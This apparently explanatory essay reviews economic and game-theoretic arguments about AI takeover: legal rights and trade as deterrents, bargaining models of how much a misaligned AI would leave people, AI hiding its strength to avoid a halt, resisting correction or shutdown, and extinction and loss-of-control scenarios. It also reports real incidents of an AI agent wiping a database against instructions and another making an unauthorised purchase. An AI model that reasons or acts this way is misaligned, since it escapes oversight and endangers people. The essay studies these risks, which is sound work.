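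This reply assumes that people would get a warning in time, but an AI that waited until it was sure of winning would not give one. The reply also makes the rights less useful for keeping the peace, because the easier it is for frightened people to cancel them, the less an AI can count on future trade. In the daily-trade example, even a 0.1 percent chance of cancellation each day made attack the better choice. A law that allowed emergency shutdown only on strict and public grounds would reduce this problem, though an AI would still have to trust people to apply it fairly.

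### AI that grows rich

An AI that can keep what it earns can also buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein worry most about an AI of moderate power that keeps the peace because trade is profitable, uses its earnings to become much stronger, and attacks once people can no longer hurt it. People would lose that war, though they might have won an earlier one, even if with heavy losses.

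Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. It would set penalties according to how far a violation moved an AI towards being uncontrollable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Such penalties become possible only once an AI has property and contracts to lose. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights that people have. An AI with a right to privacy could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and one with a right to reproduce could copy itself until AI systems far outnumbered people.

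People could also give AI more to lose by attacking them. One suggestion is a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if AI took over. This might hurt an AI badly while doing much less damage to people, who can do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

The duties would be hard to enforce against a rich AI that could pay people to act for it or lobby to weaken the rules. Salib and Goldstein mainly reply that, without rights, an AI of moderate power would try to defeat people as soon as it had a good opportunity, so at worst the rights would delay a war that was coming anyway. This follows from their prisoner's dilemma, but if people could instead keep such an AI under control, or avoid building it, granting it rights might create a danger they could have escaped. Salib and Goldstein say a ban on building such systems until they are safe might be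 wise if feasible, but they see serious political and practical barriers.

They admit that the scheme would not work against the most capable AI. A system that could defeat people with almost no losses, and wanted nothing they could provide, would have no reason to trade with them or to fear losing its rights. If the first AI considered for rights were already this strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect that only an extremely powerful AI could win so easily, since it would have to do so before people could destroy the resources it wanted. But trade can lose its value for a less powerful AI too. If it mainly lacks energy, which people also need to live, it may gain more by taking the power stations than by paying people for their work.

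## What happens when AI no longer needs people

Trade can restrain an AI only while people have something worth buying. Economists have long argued that a party can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything, so a superintelligence might still have a use for human work even if it could do every job better than any person.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day surpass people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each party should do the work it is best at relative to the other work it could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else still hires a secretary, because time spent typing is time he cannot spend on deals.

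Smith applies this to AI. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as an AI doctor or $2,000 as an AI engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for the computing and would still have to choose between them.

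The argument requires a limit on the supply of AI that does not also apply to people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not, because people need it too. Smith therefore makes an exception: if energy were the only limit on AI production, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. He expects governments to prevent this, and he doubts that energy will be the only limit, since chip factories keep getting more expensive while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits.

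Comparative advantage does not guarantee a good wage either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle explains who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. Suppose an hour of computing power is worth $2,000 whether it is used for engineering or medicine. A human doctor who is a fifth as productive as the computer can charge up to $400 an hour, because replacing her would cost that much. If the computing power were worth only $20 an hour, she could charge at most $4.

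Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that when AI can do all economically valuable work, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. The economy keeps growing as people add computing power, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages would no longer rise with economic growth as they do today (Fortune, 2026).

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their value. In the Hoover Institution's *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, the historian Matthew Lowenstein says that early industry increased the demand for them. Railways replaced horses over long distances but created so much traffic that horses had more short-distance work than before. Then motor vehicles and farm machinery became able to do almost everything a horse could. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about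 3 million in 1970. People were fond of horses but still stopped using so much land to grow their feed. A long period in which technology makes human work more valuable is therefore weak evidence that it always will.

The analogy is flawed, though, because horses never traded with anyone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that *comparative advantage* predicts gains relative to being left alone, so it applies only to parties who can refuse a deal and keep what they have. A conqueror can divide up work efficiently without making the conquered better off. To rely on trade with a much stronger AI, we need a reason to think it would pay for things it could simply take.

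### Thompson's four situations

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) offers several such reasons. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one by one.

In the first situation, people can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity or computing power. The AI prefers stealing to buying, and buying to being punished. It will buy if the threat is believable, which requires that punishing it harms people less than putting up with the theft. If a theft does them 5 units of harm and punishment does them 3, the AI buys. If punishment does them 8, the AI can expect them to do nothing, so it steals.

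In the second, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas, and people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can seize everything at once or *skim*, meaning take little enough that people stay. Suppose it gets 10 by seizing everything, then 2 in each later period because people have left. Skimming brings in 6 in every period. If the AI values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, it will skim if

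6 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 10 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. A sufficiently patient AI therefore leaves people something. This protection disappears if the rivals work together or people cannot move.

In the third situation, there is only one AI and no escape. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in what the subjects produce. If the AI takes everything, people have less reason to produce. By the same calculation as for skimming, a patient AI will instead tax them and leave enough to keep them working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend to make it accept shutdown, might remove this protection. He also argues that a patient slave owner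 would provide food, healthcare and education as far as they raised output.

In the fourth, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people and no stake in what happens to them later. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves little worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance for goods people will make later. Suppose buying the goods is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3. It will pay in advance if it values goods delivered later at 60 percent or more of what they would be worth now. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

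Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot escape, and the AI is short-sighted. People fare worse in each successive situation, but he thinks power and misalignment alone are not enough to cause catastrophe.

In most of these situations, the AI does not seize what people have because it gains more in the long run from their work. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, it might do better to design nanomachines and leave the zinc to people. His result is useful for AI that still profits from human work, but we cannot tell from it how long that will last.

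### What a peaceful bargain guarantees

Mohseni asks what happens as AI comes to need people less. His model mainly depends on four things:

- the AI's *capability*, which is how much it can produce of whatever it pursues from each unit of resources;
- its *independence*, which is the fraction of its output that it could keep up without people, from 0 to 1;
- the cost that each side would suffer if bargaining failed;
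- the AI's degree of *care*, which is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1.

People and AI share one unit of resources. If people hold a share *x*, their welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is the productivity of the resources they hold. Before AI, they held the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.632.

Each side's *disagreement point* is what it would be left with if bargaining failed. People who reject a bad offer can't return to life before AI, because the AI still exists and may fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials. Suppose people would lose half of their former welfare as a result, leaving them with 0.316. They would then be better off accepting any offer worth more than that. A deal worth 0.4 to them would be peaceful and better for both sides than no deal, yet people would be much worse off than before AI. Bargaining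 theory guarantees people at least their disagreement point, but that point can be lower than their welfare before AI.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that as AI systems have less to lose from war, they can make people worse and worse offers, until they offer only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett replies that people should still end up better off than if AI had never existed, because AI will make the economy much larger and even an imperfect deal could pay for a comfortable retirement. But even if an AI could easily afford such a deal, it would still need a reason to offer it if it didn't care about people.

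### How much people can get through leverage

Mohseni's answer is that people need *leverage*, the power to withhold something the AI needs or to impose costs on it. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive. People then match their former welfare when

1 − *e*^(−10*x*) = 0.632,

which gives *x* = 0.1. They need only a tenth of all resources.

An AI that does not care about people will give up resources only in return for their help. If its capability is *k*, it produces *k*(1 − *x*) with their help. On its own, it would have all the resources but produce only *k* times its independence. It therefore gains from a deal only if

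*x* < 1 − independence.

People need 0.1 to stay as well off as before, so trade alone can keep them there only while the AI's independence is below 0.9. At 0.95, the AI would give up at most 0.05, which would bring people's welfare to only 0.393. Capability cancels out of this calculation, so an enormously capable AI that still depended on people would have just as strong a reason to trade with them as a weaker one.

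An AI's dependence on people makes a deal that benefits both sides possible but does not guarantee it. If the AI has strong bargaining power, it may give people only enough to keep them working. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values. His condition for a mutually beneficial deal held in 62 percent of them, but the bargain benefited both sides in only 37 percent. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

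Competition between AI systems would raise people's share, but at most to the full value of their help, which is 1 − independence. Thompson's rival AIs would therefore do little to protect people whose work had almost no value to any of them.

The other kind of leverage is the threat of damage. Even a fully independent AI would leave people a tenth of the resources if it would lose more than a tenth of its output by refusing. If people could destroy 5 units of output, an AI with a capability of 10 would lose half its output, while one with a capability of 1,000 would lose only half a percent. Once capability reaches 50, the threat is no longer enough unless people also become able to do more damage.

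Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, live inside much larger hosts. Most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, giving the host control over them. One microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made them unnecessary. Mohseni concludes that a weaker partner lasts either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction, as people do with domestic animals. The second arrangement might keep humanity alive without leaving it in charge of its own future.

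### How much care would be needed

Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI's care. By the rule given earlier for aims that nothing can satisfy, its degree of care must be at least *kx* / (*kx* + *b*), where *b* is people's former welfare, 0.632. The result depends on how quickly capability grows compared with the productivity of resources in human hands:

| AI's capability | Productivity in human hands | Share people need | Minimum degree of care |
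|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 |

In the third row, people have become so productive that they need only a thousandth of all resources, and the required care is no higher than in the first row. If human productivity grows as fast as capability, *kx* stays at 1 and the minimum required care stays at 0.61.

These are lower bounds. If the AI could dictate terms, the care required in the first and third rows would be 0.73. The exact figures depend on the choice of units.

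### Halting AI and controlling what it needs

People could try to stop the development of more capable AI while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's model, they do so if they expect a later bargain to be worse for them than the present one. Because of the commitment problem, this can leave both sides worse off.

People can be more likely to halt AI development when the AI cares more about them. In one example, Mohseni has the AI's capability rise from 2 to 100 and varies its later independence and bargaining power. If the AI does not care about people at all, they halt development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of cases. If its degree of care is 0.8, they do so in 86 percent, because such an AI already gives them a very good deal and they have more to lose when its power grows. The share is still 43 percent when the degree of care is 0.99, and it reaches zero only just above 0.995.

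People also need to know when to stop, which is hard if highly capable systems hide their strength. Hiding works only while such systems are fairly rare. Suppose people gain 1 by continuing with a weak AI but lose 2 on average by continuing with a highly capable one. If they cannot tell which they have, they will continue as long as no more than a third of systems are highly capable. Better tests help, but a test that catches half of the systems that hide their strength deters the rest only if they lose at least half as much by hiding as they would gain by continuing.

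Even when AI depends on human supplies, not everyone has leverage. If several countries can provide the same chips, the AI can play them off against each other until each accepts a deal that leaves it no better off than it would be without one. To do better, suppliers must control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or act together.

Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of the population controls such an input. This group stays as well off as before AI, without any care from the AI, until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs a degree of care of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5, because he assumes that they have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. With the same advantages as the small group, they would need no care at that level of independence. Controlling chips may therefore give a government leverage over AI without protecting the rest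 of the world, or even its own citizens.

### Whether people would be cheap to keep

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest might give up very little by leaving people what they need. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the best case for this view. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore do this. Mohseni's formula gives a similar result. If people needed only a billionth of all resources, an AI with a capability of 1,000 would need a degree of care of only about 0.0000016.

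But keeping people alive would always use some resources, so an AI that did not care about them at all would gain slightly by taking even that last billionth. Nobody has the data to settle whether AI systems that had seized power would have even a small motive to keep people alive. Redwood Research thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that they would, because they might care a little themselves or expect others they meet, such as aliens, to reward them for it. A commenter on Redwood's post puts the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, because developers who could make AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover.

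An AI's slight care for people might not be enough to protect them, either. An impatient AI might refuse to delay its plans for their sake, and AI systems racing one another might be unable to. An AI might also satisfy its small concern by keeping people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Taking power could also involve killing many people. Although Redwood Research argues that keeping people alive would take few resources, it guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.

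If several AI systems care about people, each would prefer that another system support them. Mohseni shows that systems that support people also grow more slowly than systems that do not. One generous AI may therefore be unable to protect people for long if others with substantial resources care too little about them.

The estimate that supporting people would take a billionth of an AI's resources also counts resources throughout space that the AI could reach only in the long run. In its early years, an AI would use land, minerals and power stations on Earth, and people need far more than a billionth of those. It might treat people well if it could wait, but it would have most reason to hurry in those early years, when supporting people would take the largest share of its resources.

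### Whether AI could leave people alone

Barnett argues that AI will have less reason to harm people as they become less important. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's goals, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them. If they ran the world's major governments, their opponents might have a strong reason to attack. Similarly, AI might find it easier to destroy people once they had lost most of their influence, but it would gain less by doing so.

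He recognises that people kill wild animals without hostility, for example by clearing forests. He thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might also protect weaker agents in case newer systems overtake them, and people might enhance their own abilities to keep up. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but the comparison with hunter-gatherers is less comforting than it seems, because farmers and settlers took much of the hunter-gatherers' land to use it, whether or not its inhabitants threatened them.

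Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people no worse off if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything they had. But an AI with an insatiable aim would always have a use for their resources. A more limited aim would solve this problem, but people might also want to be able to correct the AI, and it could have a reason to resist correction.

He finds that the degree of care an AI needs in order to accept correction rises as oversight becomes more effective, but not as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose people give control half the weight in their welfare, and the AI is fully achieving its aim. If they would correct it with a probability of 0.5, it needs a degree of care of at least 0.5. If the probability is 0.9, it needs at least 0.64.

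Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might cause pollution or other harm as a by-product. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would have more reason to find a way to do so as the harm grew. However, it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing they owned.

### Where Thompson and Mohseni disagree

The most important difference between Thompson and Mohseni is over the long-term value of human work. Thompson assumes that an AI that takes everything from people loses future output. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, until it can use their resources just as well without them.

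Thompson's calculation shows that an AI has less reason to tax people instead of seizing everything if it can do their work itself. In the earlier example, the AI gets either 6 per period by taxing people, or 10 by seizing everything and 2 per period afterward. It chooses to tax if *d* is at least 0.5. If it can run the mines itself and get 5 per period after a seizure, it will tax only if *d* is at least 0.8. If it can get 6, an AI that values the future even slightly less than the present will seize everything. If it can get more than 6, it will do so even if it values the future as much as the present.

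Thompson and Mohseni also treat patience differently. For Thompson, a patient AI protects people's ability to produce because it wants to benefit from that ability later. For Mohseni, patience adds to the AI's bargaining power, which lowers the share it has to give people. Both effects can occur while the AI still needs human work, so it may have good reason to keep people productive while giving them very little.

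Finally, Thompson's standard for a good outcome is that people can avoid losing everything, while Mohseni's is that they remain at least as well off as they were before AI. People living under Thompson's patient autocrat would meet the first standard but might not meet the second. If they could never regain power over their own future, this would also be an existential catastrophe, even if the AI kept them well fed.

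Mohseni does not prove that AI will become fully independent of people. To do so, AI would probably need to do all the work people do and use robots to run the whole supply chain for its own computing. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing and prevent this. But even if people remain useful, trade alone will keep them as well off as before only if their help is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. If they need a tenth of all resources and their help adds only a twentieth to what the AI can produce, the AI will do better without them.

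## How a conflict could become an existential catastrophe

An AI that would do better without people has a reason to take what they have. It may not be able to, and if it does, people may still recover. A conflict becomes an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent, which could happen in three ways. Everyone could die. AI systems could seize power that people never win back, although many people would survive and might even live well. Or people could gradually hand over their work and decisions to AI, without any attack, until they have no say in their future and no way to regain it.

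Writers often don't distinguish between these outcomes, partly because one can lead to another. An AI that had taken control could kill the survivors later, and people who had lost their place in the economy could become unable to buy food.

Much more would have to happen before an AI that resists being switched off caused any of the three. Sienicki and Sienicki, who look for the points at which a chain of failures could stop, argue that such resistance does not imply hatred, since the AI may resist only because an interruption would get in the way of a task. Nor does resistance imply catastrophe, which would also require that the system be able to do enormous damage and have the opportunity to do it, that the safeguards around it fail, and that the harm be permanent. Each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

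Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against assuming that every existential outcome begins with a disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe, and a 5 percent chance that people never recover if it does. The risk from this path is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that people permanently lose their influence without any such catastrophe, the total risk is 2.5 percent, and an estimate that counted only disasters would miss four fifths of it.

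### Whose intention would be at work

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all people. They sort them by who, if anyone, means to kill, and tell a story for each:

| Who means to kill | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, come to outnumber people as consumers and voters, and cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve |
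| States | Countries that no longer need each other's trade hand their defences to drones, whose automatic counterattacks grow into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease in desperation |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity to end plans the killing with the help of AI |
| AI itself | Two AI systems take over with human allies, keep the survivors content, and kill them once machines can run the economy |

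Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario in the first row that fits, so no scenario belongs to two rows. They count the deaths as intended if someone means to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

The classification covers every case by construction, so it cannot show which cases are likely. Only one of its five rows involves an AI that aims to kill people. In the three rows where people intend the deaths, the AI may be doing exactly what its users ask. Making AI obedient would not prevent those deaths and might make them easier to cause.

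The stories in the first and last rows also include the other two outcomes before mass death. People in the first story lose their economic and political influence years before they starve, while those in the last live under AI control for a time.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

*Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

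In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining three possible means: nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

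The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Disease was harder to dismiss as a route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this route was likely, but could not rule it out.

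The team concluded that warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat" that could refute the team's hypothesis. However, the team was unsure how AI would help bring it about.

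In Vermeer's account, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep running without people. He thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

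The least likely step from conflict to existential catastrophe seems to be that the AI keeps running without people. Today's AI depends on people to run power stations, data centres and chip factories. If an AI killed most of them, the equipment it runs on would almost certainly stop before it could reach the last survivors. In Mohseni's model, an AI's independence from people also determines how long they keep their leverage. An AI without that independence would destroy itself by killing them, which should deter it if it has any plans for the future.

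Humanity could in principle recover as long as a few thousand people survived. But the RAND team points out that a small, scattered population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker who combined several methods would not need any one of them to kill everyone.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control could use people to carry out its plan and take as long as it liked. This is a good objection to some of the obstacles RAND describes, because secrecy and speed matter only while people can still fight back. However, extinction would then depend on the AI first taking control and still having some reason to kill people who could no longer threaten it.

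The RAND team also concluded that extinction was not plausible in its three scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. That may well be right about weapons and sabotage, but none of the scenarios covers harm as a by-product, as in Hawking's anthill. An AI that took over most of the world's farmland and energy could starve people without aiming for their extinction, and it would not need to hunt down isolated communities quickly.

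### When a loss of control becomes permanent

People already lose control of AI systems in small ways, and they usually regain it within hours. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to distinguish these incidents from irreversible losses of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the economic cost of only 12. They rated those 12 by *severity* (how many people the event harms and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

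Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. A *deviation* does limited damage and people can easily stop it. In one case, a coding system wiped a company's database after users had told it to change nothing. In another, an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They set the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold the US government has used for national-level events. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore count as a deviation, unless it did more damage than that.

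A *bounded loss of control* does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps only after very heavy losses. Eight of the 12 scenarios fit this description. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People take the systems offline, and society slowly recovers even though the AI resists removal.

A *strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all four end in extinction.

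The scale is less useful for a future in which people survive without power. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the scale cannot distinguish a brief, ruinous disaster from a mild but permanent loss. A takeover that left people prosperous might not count as a disaster. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic cost may be an imperfect measure, and they exclude slow disempowerment as too uncertain.

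For the loss in their hospital scenario to become permanent, people would have to be unable to take the systems offline, or unable to live without them. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why an off-switch might not be enough. It works well on a system that has clear boundaries and runs on known machines, but a harmful process may run through many systems in several countries, and stopping one may leave the others running. Some may provide services that people need to stay alive. Other people and machines may also have already acted on what the AI produced.

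Society could also keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to organise them. If the communications network fails, for instance, repair crews cannot coordinate, so the network stays down longer. Backups help only if they do not depend on the same network.

The path to catastrophe has four steps: a system acts against its instructions, people fail to notice or stop it, it gains control of things they cannot do without, and they permanently lose any way to recover. The last step is the most doubtful. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that people never will. Anyone who argues that the loss is permanent has to explain why no later generation could succeed. The obvious explanation is an AI that needs nothing from people, can maintain itself indefinitely, and can detect and defeat any resistance. Before AI reaches that point, people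 have a real chance of recovering because they can withhold power, parts or labour, though they may suffer terrible losses in doing so.

People could lose control of AI even without a conflict of interest. Stix and colleagues describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have enough abilities, access and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They expect economic and military competition to bring society to this state unless people manage it carefully. Either misaligned aims or an ordinary malfunction in a well-aligned system could then cause the loss of control. They also warn that people may not be able to tell when they lost control.

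### Displacement without an attack

That difficulty is greatest if nobody attacks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved slowly and never tried to seize power. Each AI system might still do what its owner asked.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

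Governments likewise need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their people. They can pay off the army and the elite without taxing the population, and they tend to be less answerable to it.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence that follows as AI takes over roles that people now fill. Competition pushes companies and countries in this direction. Wages shrink as a share of income, governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits, and machines take over policing and defence. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need human followers to survive.

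Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a dwindling share of the economy and of political decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Even the first stage is an existential catastrophe if people can never reverse it, and the second could end in extinction.

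### Whether voters and owners could stop it

Each step in this story leaves people with votes, property and the right to organise, so we might expect them to use these before it is too late. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a scheme for corporations run by AI. In response to the worry about disempowerment, it argues that governments can tax the wealth of these corporations and redistribute it. It adds that without the scheme, the returns from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

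Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse, and picture a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does. They form movements, win political fights and sometimes reverse a trend. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval, possibly before the AI arrives.

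Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. If citizens live on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes, they depend on it and have much less power to influence it. Industries also use their wealth to influence voters and politicians, as tobacco companies did for decades, and AI companies would have far more wealth.

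Ownership may not protect people much better than the vote does. England's aristocracy owned most of the land and dominated Parliament when industrialisation began, yet much of the new wealth went to other people. Shareholders who kept control of AI companies would also be under pressure to let AI make the decisions, because their competitors would be doing so.

The reply gives good reasons to doubt that state payments would protect people indefinitely. It does not establish that voters will act too late, which is the most doubtful step in its argument. The comparison with oil states is also not decisive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though its government still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Jedlička's argument also has a gap, because opposition can fail, and a violent struggle over AI could itself do lasting damage.

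People could recover more easily from slow displacement than from an attack, at least early on, since they could reverse most individual steps by changing a law or a contract. Recovery becomes harder as they lose more kinds of influence, and the order of the losses matters. A population that no longer has any economic value can still vote out a government, and if the government ignores the result, soldiers and police can refuse to defend it. Once machines have replaced the soldiers and police, people may keep the vote but have no way to enforce the result.

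## Ways to prevent catastrophe, and arguments that none will work

Most proposals for preventing catastrophe are meant to take effect while people can still reverse their losses. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the ways humanity could survive into four:

1. AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because a technical obstacle stops progress.
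2. AI could become that powerful, but people ban or limit its development.
3. AI becomes that powerful, but its aims do not lead it to destroy humanity.
4. AI becomes that powerful and some systems have dangerous aims, but people reliably detect and stop those systems.

Only one of these approaches has to work to prevent catastrophe. Legal rights for AI and human leverage over it do not fit the list well, because they are meant to prevent conflict with a powerful AI whose aims still differ from ours.

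### The chance that every route fails

If the four routes fail independently and each has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Catastrophe is more likely than survival only when each route's chance of failure is above about 84 percent, so someone can think each route will probably fail and still expect people to survive.

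This calculation treats the routes as independent, but they probably are not. Fast progress would rule out a technical limit and also leave less time to work out how to give AI safe aims. Competition makes a ban harder to agree on and tempts companies to spend less on monitoring. An AI that is good at hiding its aims could fool both the people who design it and the people who watch it.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is an even chance that the whole problem is hard or easy. If it is hard, each route fails 90 percent of the time, and if it is easy, 10 percent. Each route still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now

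0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33,

which is more than five times the earlier figure.

The failure of one route can also make another more likely to succeed. If a dangerous system evaded its monitors and caused a serious accident, governments might agree on a ban. Suppose the other three routes each have an independent 50 percent chance of failing, and that if all three fail, a ban has a 20 percent chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is then 2.5 percent.

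### A technical limit

The first route works only if progress stops below the level at which AI is dangerous, whatever method developers try. Chips, energy and data are finite, so there must be some limit, but nobody has given a good reason to think it lies below that level.

AI progress shows no sign of slowing yet. Developers measure it partly by *pretraining loss*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. OpenAI published its figures in November, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration in them over the past year or so in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

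Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall forever, but AI could keep improving even if the loss stopped falling. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

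Rendall and colleagues report sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. These steps might slow AI's effects on the economy, but they would do less to slow AI research. Even if AI's abilities levelled off near human level, that might not prevent catastrophe, since AI systems that can copy themselves could come to outnumber people.

### An international halt

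Yudkowsky and Soares see a ban on building superintelligence as the best hope. They argue that engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but that nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that got out of control. A method of controlling it would therefore have to work the first time, and they think nobody is close to having one. On this view, it does not matter who builds superintelligence, so it would not be enough for only the most careful companies, or one country, to stop.

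Their book calls for an international treaty to halt the development of more capable AI everywhere. An international authority would monitor any group of more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and publishing research on more powerful or efficient AI methods would be illegal. Countries would have to be willing to enforce these rules even against states that had not signed the treaty, by bombing a data centre if necessary.

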